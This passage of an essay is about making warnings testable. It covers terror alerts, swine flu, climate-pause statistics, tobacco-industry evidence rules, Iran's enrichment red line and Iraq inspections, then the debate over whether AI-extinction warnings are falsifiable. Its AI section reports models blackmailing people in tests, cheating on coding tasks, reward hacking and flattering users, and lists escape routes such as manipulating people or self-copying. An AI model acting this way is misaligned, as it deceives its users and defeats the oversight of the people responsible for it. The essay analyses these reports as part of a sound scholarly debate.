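The government replaced the colours in 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that alerts have an expected expiry date, though the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend an alert or cancel it early.

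An alert required a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert required one that was also specific and impending. This standard was so strict that the government issued no alerts in the system's first years. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added the bulletin, a looser form of warning. The stricter standard had prevented empty alarms, but officials evidently still wanted a way to describe a general danger.

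Bulletins also have expiry dates, which officials have used in very different ways. The Department of Homeland Security issued a bulletin about Iran on 4 January 2020 that was due to expire two weeks later. In a six-month bulletin of November 2017, the department warned that the country was in a "generational fight" against terrorists, and it was still using those words in July 2019. If officials think a threat will last for a generation, they will simply renew a six-month warning when it expires.

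An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to renew a warning. They would also have to say beforehand what would justify renewing it, so that the decision depends on evidence.

### Tests for a hazard that keeps changing

Influenza viruses change, so the absence of one strain is little evidence about the next. The CDC could reasonably have refused to rule out a flu pandemic, but it could still have said what would disprove its warning about the Fort Dix strain for the coming winter. Alexander came close to proposing such a test when he wrote to Sencer that there was still time to be cautious if no significant outbreaks had occurred by September. His suggestion included some parts of a full test, and the rest would have been easy to add. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

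| Part | Alexander's letter | A complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Further outbreaks of swine flu | The Fort Dix strain spreading between people outside Fort Dix |
| Threshold | "Significant" | At least 20 confirmed cases in each of two places |
| Date | By September | By 1 September 1976 |
| Adjudicator | None | A World Health Organization laboratory outside the United States |
| What happens if the threshold is not met | Hold off vaccination | The CDC cuts its published estimate for that winter from 10% to below 5%, and keeps the vaccine in storage unless an outbreak occurs |

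If the CDC had met these terms, it would have given up only a warning about one strain in one winter. Califano did something similar in March 1977, when he left swine flu out of his description of the influenza prospects for the coming year without having to claim that influenza had stopped being dangerous.

A warner can say in advance how much of the total danger comes from each route, so that a narrow test like this also affects her broader warning. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, half from one strain and half from all the others. If evidence then rules out the first strain, her estimate should fall to about 5%. If she still says 10%, she must explain what has made the other strains more dangerous.

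Scheduled reviews work well for hazards where evidence arrives gradually, if the reviewers have a list of assumptions to check and a default decision in case they cannot agree. In 1976 the default was to continue the swine flu vaccination program. Under Webster's rule, supporters of mass vaccination would have had to justify it again in July, when the virus had not been detected for five months.

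When a warning should expire depends on how soon the hazard would cause visible harm. An alert about an attack planned for a holiday can end soon after the holiday, and a warning about a flu strain can end after the flu season. If a disease takes ten years to produce symptoms, a one-year warning will expire long before the first patients could fall ill. In that case, officials should review the warning every year and make clear that a year without cases is not yet evidence of safety.

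## Stated tests that opponents exploited or that nobody could judge

When a warning concerns a government or threatens somebody's business, people who want the warning dismissed can exploit a published test. They can quote it without its conditions, promote a test that suits them better, or do just enough to pass. Warnings about influenza are less exposed to this, because a virus cannot change its behaviour to pass a test and few people profit from misquoting the test. Even a test that nobody exploits is of little use if the two sides cannot agree on who decides the result.

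### Fifteen years, seventeen years and the missing conditions

By 2008 the Earth's surface had warmed only slightly in ten years, and sceptics such as Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister, were questioning the predictions of substantial warming. Knight and eight colleagues replied in *Global Climate*, a chapter that Thorne (2009) edited for the American Meteorological Society's report on the climate of 2008. They asked whether the decade had falsified the predictions.

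From 1999 to 2008 the Earth's surface warmed by 0.07°C, while climate scientists expected about 0.2°C per decade. Knight and his colleagues first removed the effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures around the world, and of its cold counterpart, La Niña. The adjusted trend was zero, even further below the predictions.

They then looked at ten simulations in which the climate warmed at about the expected rate in the long run. In 700 simulated years they found 17 separate decades about as flat as the real one, nearly a quarter of the total. But the simulations ruled out a zero trend over 15 years or more at the 95% level. They wrote that a pause that long would be needed to create "a discrepancy with the expected present-day warming rate".

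This is more than most warners offer, because it specifies an observation (the surface temperature, adjusted for El Niño) and a threshold. But it leaves open when the 15 years should start and who should choose between the three main temperature records. Fifteen flat years would also have counted only indirectly against the claim that people are warming the planet, though they would have counted directly against a warming rate of 0.2°C per decade.

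The second number came from research on a different question. In *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011) used satellite measurements of the lower troposphere, roughly the lowest five miles of the atmosphere, to study how long a temperature record must be before human influence stands out from natural variation. Over ten years, the warming trend was about as large as the natural variation in trends. Over 32 years, it was more than 3.9 times as large. For periods longer than 17 years, the average observed trend exceeded 95% of the trends that models produced without human influence. They concluded that detecting human influence takes at least 17 years of data.

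If the engineer in the dam example says she needs at least 17 days of samples to detect erosion, 17 clear days do not prove that the dam is sound. Santer and his colleagues wrote that one decade of minimal warming does not disprove human influence, but they did not say how long a period would. The press release from Santer's own laboratory, reprinted in Hartz (2011), *Separating signal and noise in climate warming*, was the first to omit a condition. Its opening sentence gives the 17 years without mentioning that the figure comes from tropospheric data.

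Christopher Monckton, a British campaigner against climate policy, used both the 15-year and 17-year figures in a long series of blog posts. Each month he took the satellite record compiled by the company Remote Sensing Systems and looked for the longest period, ending in the present, that showed no warming. By late 2015 that period had reached 18 years and 9 months, longer than either figure.

He used the wrong data for the 15-year test, since Knight and his colleagues had specified surface temperatures with the effect of El Niño removed. His start date was a bigger problem, because his periods began shortly before the very strong El Niño of 1997 and 1998, which raised temperatures at the start and so flattened the trend. Someone who tries every start date and keeps the best one is also far more likely to find a flat period by chance than someone who tests a single period, so the 95% level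 no longer applies.

Opponents can also apply a condition to only one side of a comparison. In 2011 the climatologist John Christy told a committee of the US Congress that models showed three times as much warming of the troposphere as satellites did. According to Santer and colleagues, he had removed the effects of El Niño and volcanoes from the satellite data but not from the models, cutting the observed trend from 0.14 to 0.09°C per decade. When they treated both alike, the models' average trend was at most 1.73 times the observed one.

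The critics still had a fair complaint. Over periods of 10 to 32 years, the troposphere warmed on average 1.35 to 1.55 times as fast in the models as in the satellite data, depending on the version of the data. Santer and his colleagues reported this themselves and suggested several causes, such as cooling influences that many of the simulations left out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found in 2013 that 111 of 114 simulations showed more surface warming between 1998 and 2012 than had been observed.

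The 15-year test could not have caught predictions that were twice the actual rate of warming. If the planet were warming at 0.1°C per decade, half the expected rate, it might never go 15 years without warming, and the predictions would pass. A better threshold would have been a rate, such as less than 0.1°C per decade over 20 years.

Knight and colleagues had also predicted that warming would resume "in the next few years", and it did, if a little late. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record for surface temperature, and 2023 and 2024 were hotter still. Monckton's flat period disappeared early in 2016, when another El Niño raised temperatures at the end of it. In 2017 Remote Sensing Systems revised its record, which then showed considerably faster warming. Monckton could reasonably object to the revision of a record he had already used, and nobody had said in 2009 which version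 would count.

The scientists had reason to publish a number, because their critics would otherwise have kept using their own. Lawson and others were already treating ten years without warming as a refutation before anyone had proposed 15, and a correct prediction of warming would fail that ten-year test about a quarter of the time.

### A threshold that secondhand smoke could not reach

In the 1990s the cigarette company Philip Morris promoted a test for other people's warnings. Epidemiologists had found that non-smokers exposed to secondhand smoke got lung cancer more often, and in 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency classed the smoke as a human carcinogen. Europe still had looser restrictions than the United States, and Philip Morris hoped to prevent tighter ones.

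Epidemiologists use relative risk to measure how many times more common a disease is among people exposed to a hazard than among others. Philip Morris adapted a code called "good epidemiology practices" that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had drafted. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, the company's version would have made officials disregard any relative risk below 2.0.

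The International Agency for Research on Cancer was then running a large European study of secondhand smoke. The study found a relative risk of 1.16 for people married to smokers and 1.17 for people exposed at work. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) reports that the company's campaign aimed particularly to undermine this study, and that between 1994 and 2000 it was connected to seemingly independent seminars on the code in America, Europe and China. The evidence comes from internal company papers analysed in Ong and Glantz's *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001).

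A relative risk threshold of 2.0 is hardly a test of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. A good study will find a relative risk near 1.16 if the smoke raises the risk by 16%, and about 1.0 if it is harmless, and both are below the threshold. Since a result below 2.0 is almost equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the result is almost no evidence about whether the smoke is dangerous. Philip Morris could have paid for a perfect study of ten million people without risking a result above the threshold.

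Such a rule could hide a lot of harm. Suppose 10 million non-smokers live with smokers, and 1% of them would get lung cancer anyway. A 16% increase would add 16,000 cancers. The rule would require officials to disregard any increase smaller than 100,000 cancers.

The figure of 2.0 does have a legitimate use in court. *Epidemiological evidence in law* explains, in a comment on a South Korean tobacco case, that a relative risk (RR) above 2 means the exposure probably caused a typical exposed patient's disease. The probability is 1 − 1/RR, which is 50% for a relative risk of 2 and about 14% for 1.16. Even in court, this is only a lower bound, and other evidence can raise it. Unlike a judge deciding about one person's cancer, a health ministry has to consider all 16,000.

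Small relative risks also call for caution, because a modest flaw in a study can produce one. For example, some people who say they have never smoked are former smokers, and they may be more likely to be married to smokers. The European result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.44), so a scientist could fairly refuse to rely on that study alone. But the proposed rule would have thrown out every study with a similar result, even if fifty of them agreed.

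Scientists want high standards, which made the campaign for guidelines on good practice hard to oppose. Grandjean (2008), an epidemiologist, writes that the call for guidelines "backfired" when people used strict rules to dismiss findings they disliked for other reasons. He adds that people label inconclusive studies "negative" and treat them as evidence of no risk, when they are uninformative.

By late 2000 the European Union had adopted no such rule. The American classification also survived, though an industry legal challenge left it in doubt until 2002. Philip Morris had some success in shaping American laws on the quality of scientific data and access to it. British American Tobacco pursued a similar plan. In a 1995 document that Bero reproduces, the company's managers expected a legal requirement for "structured risk assessment" to "remove the possibility" of smoking restrictions based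 on claims about risk.

Epidemiologists could have answered with their own test, such as promising to withdraw the warning if all the sound studies combined put the relative risk below 1.05 with 95% confidence. Harmless smoke would pass that test once the studies were large enough, and smoke that raised the risk by 16% would almost certainly fail. Philip Morris would then have had to explain why its threshold was better.

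### Iran's uranium and a red line without a number

On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran from enriching enough uranium for a nuclear weapon. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in a bomb. Reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

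In the official transcript, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), Netanyahu drew the line "before Iran completes the second stage" of enrichment. Completing that stage meant having enough 20% uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. He said that at current rates Iran would do so by the following spring or summer. He based this on public reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, so anyone could check it.

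Netanyahu's red line marked the point for action and didn't state what would prove his warning wrong. He also didn't say how many kilograms of enriched uranium would cross it, or what Israel would do then. Journalists and analysts supplied both answers. Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* put the limit at 240 to 250 kilograms and said Israel would attack at that point. Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) used 225. Carnegie Endowment (2013) called the reports of 240 kilograms unconfirmed and said about 200 might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. DW's *Israel draws Iranian red line* reported that Iran would reach "70 percent enrichment" by the next summer, but Netanyahu had said that Iran had completed the first of three stages and was already 70% of the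 way to a bomb.

Iran kept producing uranium enriched to 20%, but it converted much of it from the gas that centrifuges use into a solid oxide, to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. By May 2013 it had produced 324 kilograms and converted 142 of them. That left 182 kilograms, just below most versions of the line.

| Date of IAEA figure | 20% uranium left as gas | If the line is at 200 kg | If the line is at 240 kg |
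|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 167 kg | 33 kg below | 73 kg below |
| May 2013 | 182 kg | 18 kg below | 58 kg below |
| August 2013 | 186 kg | 14 kg below | 54 kg below |
| January 2014 | 209 kg | 9 kg above | 31 kg below |

Ynetnews reported that Iran's uranium stock grew in late 2013 partly because Iran had stopped converting gas between August and November, in part for maintenance. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack. If he was right, the red line worked much as Netanyahu had predicted when he said that Iran would "back down". But the stock's growth had begun to slow in the second half of 2012, possibly before Netanyahu's speech, and the press had already reported that Israel had a limit in mind.

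Analysts also disagreed about whether the oxide counted. The Washington Institute argued that most of it should, because Iran could turn it back into gas fairly easily. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* estimated in 2014 that this would take months and that the oxide would then be enough for a weapon. Netanyahu had said the line came before Iran was "a few months away or a few weeks away" from having enough uranium for a bomb. Iran stayed below the line if only gas counts, but it could be said to have crossed it if the test is how many months away it was. The IAEA measured the uranium, but nobody had asked it to decide whether Iran had crossed the line.

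Converting the uranium was partly a trick, but it also added months to any attempt to build a bomb. In August 2013, the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran* judged it unlikely that Iran could rush to weapons-grade uranium without inspectors noticing. In the dam example, the operator would have let the mud settle in a pond before the gauge and also lowered the water a little.

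Meanwhile Iran installed thousands more centrifuges, which would let it enrich the same stock faster, so staying under a fixed weight became less reassuring every month. According to a United Nations summary, Israel warned in a later speech, after Hassan Rouhani was elected Iran's president, that Iran was preparing to race across the line.

Israel also learned little about Iran's intentions from the fact that Iran stayed below the line. Suppose 90% of governments that want a bomb eventually would stay below a limit they knew about, as would 95% of governments that do not want one. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.95, so a sceptic who saw a 50% chance that Iran wanted a bomb should lower it to just under 49%. Passing a test is weak evidence of innocence when the suspect knows the test, so Netanyahu had no obvious reason to tone down his warning.

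Diplomacy superseded the red line. Under an interim agreement reached with six world powers in November 2013, Iran diluted or converted all 209 kilograms of its 20% enriched uranium by July 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory*. A fuller agreement followed in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond 20%. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% by the time Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 (Middle East Online's *IAEA says Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock grew before Israeli attack* (2025)).

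### Who was to say that Iraq had disarmed

In 2002 the American and British governments were warning that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons. In November, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave him a "final opportunity" to disarm, and required a full declaration of his weapons programmes and complete cooperation with inspectors. That winter the inspectors had to establish that Iraq did not have such weapons, which is harder than weighing a known stock of uranium.

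Iraq declared that it had no weapons of mass destruction, but it would have said so whether or not it had disarmed. It had destroyed its old stocks without keeping complete records, so it could not account for all the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council not to assume that the missing material still existed. The American and British governments treated the gaps in the records as signs of concealment.

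In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis found that analysts expected Iraq to hide its weapons well, so finding none did not trouble them. He thought their belief that Iraq had weapons was reasonable given Saddam's past deceptions, but that they held it with far too much confidence.

Each failed search should have made even a well-hidden arsenal less likely. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that the weapons existed and thought a round of inspections had an 80% chance of missing them. One round that found nothing should lower the estimate only to 88%, but ten independent rounds should lower it to about 49%. Real inspections are not independent, since all of them can miss the same good hiding place, so the drop should have been smaller. An analyst who does not lower the estimate at all has made the warning untestable in principle.

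In March 2003 Britain proposed six benchmarks for Saddam Hussein to meet. He was to admit on television, in Arabic, that he had hidden banned weapons, and promise to give them up. He was also to let at least 30 scientists travel abroad for interviews, hand over his remaining anthrax or prove he had destroyed it, finish destroying his al-Samoud missiles, account for his unmanned aircraft, and surrender his mobile biological laboratories.

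The benchmarks were much more definite than a demand to "cooperate". Iraq could meet the one about missiles, and was already destroying them. But if Iraq had already disarmed, it had no laboratories to hand over and could confess to hiding weapons only by lying, so a guilty government could have met those two benchmarks more easily than an innocent one. France rejected the benchmarks, and the Council never voted on them.

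There was also no agreement on who would judge whether Iraq had failed. The resolution required inspectors to report and the Council to meet to consider the situation, but it did not specify whether the Council had to make that judgment. France and Russia thought the Council did have to, while the United States thought it could decide for itself. Blix had the best information but no power to decide. On 7 March he said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

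Britain's attorney general asked Tony Blair, the prime minister, to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Blair did. Blair had therefore both issued the warning and ruled that it was right. *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016), from Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry, found it unclear what specific grounds he had relied on. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, and the American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

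### Several indicators, sealed tests and named judges

Using several indicators is the simplest defence against someone who passes a test without removing the danger. Israel could have set limits for the gas, the oxide and the number of centrifuges, and Iran would then have had to stay within all three. The warner must also say how to combine the results. Suppose a climate scientist names five independent measures of warming, and each has a 5% chance of looking flat by chance. The probability that at least one looks flat is about 23%, and critics will quote whichever one does. If the scientist says beforehand that at least three must look flat to refute the warning, the probability of a false refutation falls to about 0.1%. Real measures of warming tend to rise and fall together, so the gain would be smaller.

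A warner could also keep her test secret until an agreed date. She would write out all five parts of her criterion, leave the document with a notary or a scientific academy, and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. Until the document was opened, nobody could misquote the test or adjust their behaviour to pass it. Afterwards, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that she had not changed a word. This is more secretive than the economists' model of hidden scoring rules, in which the worker knows the possible tests.

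A warner could submit ten contradictory sealed tests and reveal only the one that suited her, so the academy would have to keep a public list of her submissions and open all of them. It should also check at the start that each document contains a real test, since critics cannot object to a bad threshold they have not seen. If Knight and his colleagues had sealed their 15-year test, nobody could have pointed out beforehand that a warming rate of half the prediction would pass.

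A sealed test is also useless as a deterrent. Netanyahu wanted Iran to see the line and stop short of it, which Iran could not have done if only a notary knew where the line was. Sealing therefore works better for a test that would prove a warning wrong than for a threshold that would trigger action. It also suits hazards controlled by someone who might cheat. Someone warning about the climate may as well publish the test, because the climate does not react to it. Sealing would have achieved nothing against Philip Morris, which brought its own test.

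Naming an adjudicator would have helped in more of these cases, provided that both sides had agreed on one early and specified what it should rule on. Someone had to choose the temperature record, version and start date for the climate test, and decide whether oxide counted for Iran. If the two sides trust nobody in common, each can name one judge and let those two choose a third, as companies often do in commercial arbitration. The judge should have no stake in the answer, which rules out a prime minister who wants to go to war or an AI company deciding whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold.

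Written rules protect an adjudicator from accusations of bias, but they also give power to whoever writes them. If British American Tobacco could get favourable rules for assessing evidence into law, it did not need to corrupt any officials. Both sides should therefore test the rules on cases where everyone knows the answer. A rule requiring a relative risk of at least 2.0, for example, would dismiss any real hazard that increases a common disease by half. Britain's benchmarks for Iraq would have failed a similar test on South Africa, which really had given up its nuclear weapons and so had no bomb left to surrender.

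An adjudicator cannot force a powerful government to accept a ruling. If the Security Council had appointed Blix to decide whether Iraq had disarmed, the United States could still have invaded, but it would have had to reject his ruling in public.

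## The dispute over whether warnings of AI catastrophe can be tested

People who argue about artificial intelligence disagree about whether anything they might see before a catastrophe would be evidence for or against the warning, whereas everyone who argued about Iraq agreed on what a stockpile of nerve gas would look like.

In a June 2023 essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He was asking for a disconfirmation criterion. He also asked how anyone would know that they were entering a danger zone, which is closer to asking for a trigger. According to Andreessen, people who warn of catastrophe mostly replied that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen, which is a demand that no evidence could meet.

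Andreessen did not say what would prove his own view wrong either. He wrote that AI is a machine and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He also dismissed some warners by saying they are paid to be alarmed, so readers may fairly consider his own financial interests too. TIME reports that his fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made the charge more carefully, against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will have goals very different from ours, and will kill everyone once it becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people). Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize,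 a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models and hopes to automate all work. The ban on advanced AI that Yudkowsky and Soares want would put Mechanize out of business.

The essay argues that a theory about how AI training works should predict something about the systems that come before superintelligence, and it calls a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable". It says that demanding an unfriendly superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. It also criticizes the book's main chapter on the subject for containing a long story about an imaginary AI company and almost no research on real models.

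The book's online appendix lists six real cases of AI misbehaviour. Models blackmailed people in tests, chose to kill a person in an invented scenario, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users and encouraged delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is recognisably human, so it supports the opposite theory.

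The two parts of this criticism are hard to reconcile, because if the six cases really count against the theory, then it can be tested and has failed. Barnett and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares always find their theory compatible with new evidence, either because they reinterpret old claims or because those claims were too vague. The difference would have mattered to Popper, who accused astrologers of vagueness and Marx's followers of reinterpretation.

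The six cases also do not settle whether the drives are alien. A model that learned from human writing would probably blackmail people in a human way whatever its ultimate goal. Nobody had said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien, so each side could classify the cases to support its own view.

### Whether weak systems reveal anything about strong ones

When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk, one reader replied that the dangerous behaviour may not show up until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way to deceive trainers that today's models can't yet carry out, there is reason to worry about later models that could. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that a chatbot's friendly talk is poor evidence of what it would do with more power, because companies train it over and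 over until it talks like a helpful assistant.

Barnett and colleagues object that people could say the same of anyone. A co-worker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out how much we already know about co-workers. Millions of them have brought in food and hardly any have poisoned it, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. A dangerous model and a harmless one would both chat pleasantly, so the likelihood ratio for pleasant chat is close to one, as it was when Iran stayed below a limit it knew about.

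So the reply is sound when applied to chatbots' good behaviour. But anyone who uses it should say how capable a system must be before its good behaviour counts as evidence against the warning. The threshold might be a system that can work alone for a month and can often tell when researchers are testing it. If they never set a threshold, they can dismiss every well-behaved generation of systems as still too weak.

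She also can't treat weak systems as evidence only when they misbehave. Suppose she put the danger at 20%, thought there was a 40% chance that some model would resort to blackmail in tests, and would raise her estimate to 30% if one did. Then, as with clear water at the dam, seeing no blackmail should have lowered her estimate, to about 13%. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the blackmail as support, so its absence should have counted against their view.

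Sceptics, too, guarantee their conclusion in advance when they dismiss bad behaviour in contrived tests but count good behaviour in easy ones. The forum reader complained that when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in a laboratory, critics call the set-up artificial, though its purpose was only to show that such behaviour is possible.

### Whether there has to be an early sign

Yudkowsky has argued that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. A chess player can be sure that the best chess program will beat her without being able to predict any of its moves. Another defender of the argument gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say whether it will decay in the next minute, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion.

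Both examples are correct, but we trust them because people have tested them many times. Physicists have counted decays in huge numbers of atoms, and chess programs have played thousands of games against strong players. There is no such record for superintelligent AI. Critics prefer to compare the warning with a forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth. An astronomer who can predict the impact may not know the asteroid's colour, but she can also say where it will appear in the sky next month.

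Barnett has pressed this point against MIRI for years. As he understood them, several people there put the chance of human extinction this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He thought that anyone with a model good enough to justify 80% should be able to use it to predict some earlier event. That seems right to me, because a warner who says 80% or more claims to understand the technology. The argument is much weaker against a warner who says 10%, since she may say so because she doesn't understand the technology well. The cost-loss rule can justify expensive precautions even at that level.

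The two sides disagree about something observable before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be a sharp gap between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI that would succeed if it tried, so every safety method has to work on the first real attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They compare the AI of that period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems in such systems, as people have with each generation of language models so far.

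Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about dragons. If people enslave young dragons, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because once they are big enough they will "look at each other and nod" and roast their masters. If AI is like this, good behaviour throughout the middle period would prove nothing, and the warning would be compatible with any behaviour. But researchers have begun to study the calculations inside AI models, and warners could say what they expect those researchers to find by a certain date. Barnett and colleagues' forecast is no more complete than the warners', since they don't say how many failed corrections, over how many years, would prove them wrong.

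Yudkowsky also argued in a 2017 essay that there will be no "fire alarm" for AI that matches human abilities across the board. His argument was about how people react to evidence, though it is often read as a claim that there will be no evidence. He described a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. A fire alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected every sign of advanced AI to remain open to dispute, though he changed his own mind somewhat when a program beat the best players of the board game Go in 2016.

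This is a reason to doubt that people will ever agree a test has been met, though a named adjudicator could partly fix that problem. It isn't a reason to stop looking for warning signs, but one reader thanked Yudkowsky and wrote that he had been waiting for them and would probably now stop.

### Models too simple to contain the danger

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give a more systematic reason why a test may be hard to find. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by a powerful enough AI, would lead to human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. They argue that nobody should test it directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect experiments usually require building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if it is real. That leaves theoretical models, so they ask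 what such a model would have to include.

They illustrate the problem with a rocket that Alice has pointed at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Even a very rough model might settle their disagreement if it includes the Moon's motion, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however precise it is.

The argument for extinction has four steps, and each one requires something of the model.

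| Step in the argument | What the model must contain |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they value | No ready-made "help" and "harm" buttons, because the AI must deal with messy things such as people and happiness |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal will take its surroundings apart for resources | A world in which almost everything can be taken apart |
| People need those surroundings to live | Outcomes that stand for human extinction |
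| A powerful AI can get around any restriction | At least one way out, such as people it can manipulate, copies it can make of itself, restraints it can break, or facts its designers didn't know |

To prove anything rigorously, experts must also be able to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best. They can do that for simple games and some kinds of poker, but those games are much too simple to meet the other conditions. The real world meets those conditions, but nobody can work out the best strategy for it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real.

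They are right to say "might", because they give examples to show that none of their conditions is redundant but don't prove that no solvable model could meet them all. They also suggest that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each in a simpler model, and that a model too complex for proofs could still be used for experiments. The claim they describe is therefore untestable in practice for now, but not in principle.

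Someone who warns of AI catastrophe may cite this paper to explain why she names no test. But if no existing model can show whether the danger is real, she can't have got a probability of 95% from one, and a sceptic can't have got 0.1% from one either. The hypothesis also assumes unlimited power to pursue a goal, which real systems may never have.

### Whether sceptics do any better

In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Nobody spoke at first. Eventually two answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken earlier.

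One panellist said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% right, and this panellist was confident that none would get 80 or 90% within two years, whatever method people used. This answer has an observation, a threshold and a date. Within months a program reached 70%. Programs passed 80% in 2019, probably just after the two years had run out, so the panellist seems to have been narrowly right.

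Yudkowsky is the only source for the silence, and he had a stake in the story. His question was about how soon AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Still, it is a good question because it is hard to answer by expressing a general attitude. Someone could just as well ask him how capable an AI system would have to be, and how long it would have to run without trouble, before he lowered his estimate of the danger.

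Some of Yudkowsky's defenders go further and say that neither side can object that the other's view is untestable. If warners and sceptics expect the same events right up to the catastrophe, nothing that happens before it can test one view against the other. One critic answered that only the warning can never be refuted, because it has no date. This is true, but before any catastrophe the sceptic's claim is about as hard to refute as the warner's, so the difference doesn't help anyone who has to decide by then.

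The defenders also say that warners publish far more of their reasoning than sceptics, who only pick at it and celebrate its mistakes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides a rough check. It used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, an interview programme popular in the technology industry. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The pessimists' arguments were slightly fuller, but by less than half a premise, and the figures cover every topic in the interviews, including jobs.

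The pessimist Roman Yampolskiy gave many reasons for his claim that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, but they do not make the claim easier to test. No observation could refute it, because a system that has been safe for fifty years might still fail in the fifty-first. Yann LeCun, an optimist, argued that each person's own AI assistant will block manipulation by hostile AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That prediction could turn out to be false, but he gave no date for it in the summary that Koçak and colleagues print. They found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but differ over how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from its failures.

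In the debate on extinction, opposing speakers likewise seldom disagreed about present facts, but mainly about forecasts and what causes what. If a forecast includes a date, people can wait and check it. Claims about causes are harder to check, partly because speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated.

People who warn of catastrophe also sometimes claim credit for predictions that fit the sceptics' view as well as their own. Some say that MIRI foresaw reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. But a forum reader pointed out that researchers had already described it in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Sceptics who knew this work would also have expected reward hacking in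 later systems, so its appearance there is only weak evidence for MIRI's view.

A bet can make both sides commit themselves, and readers of the forum tried to arrange one. A sceptic offered up to $10,000 against the early arrival of transformative AI. The other reader said that money would be worthless to him if he won, so he would have to receive it now and pay it back with interest if the world was still normal in 2035. The sceptic calculated that he would need 2.56 times his stake back, because ordinary investments would have multiplied it by 1.92 in that time and he saw a one in four chance that the other reader would fail to pay for some ordinary reason. The odds would therefore have depended partly on how far the two trusted each other. The same sceptic put the chance that a single AI or person would come to dominate everyone else within ten years at less than 0.001%, which he called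 "just a guess".

### What it proved when chatbots understood human values

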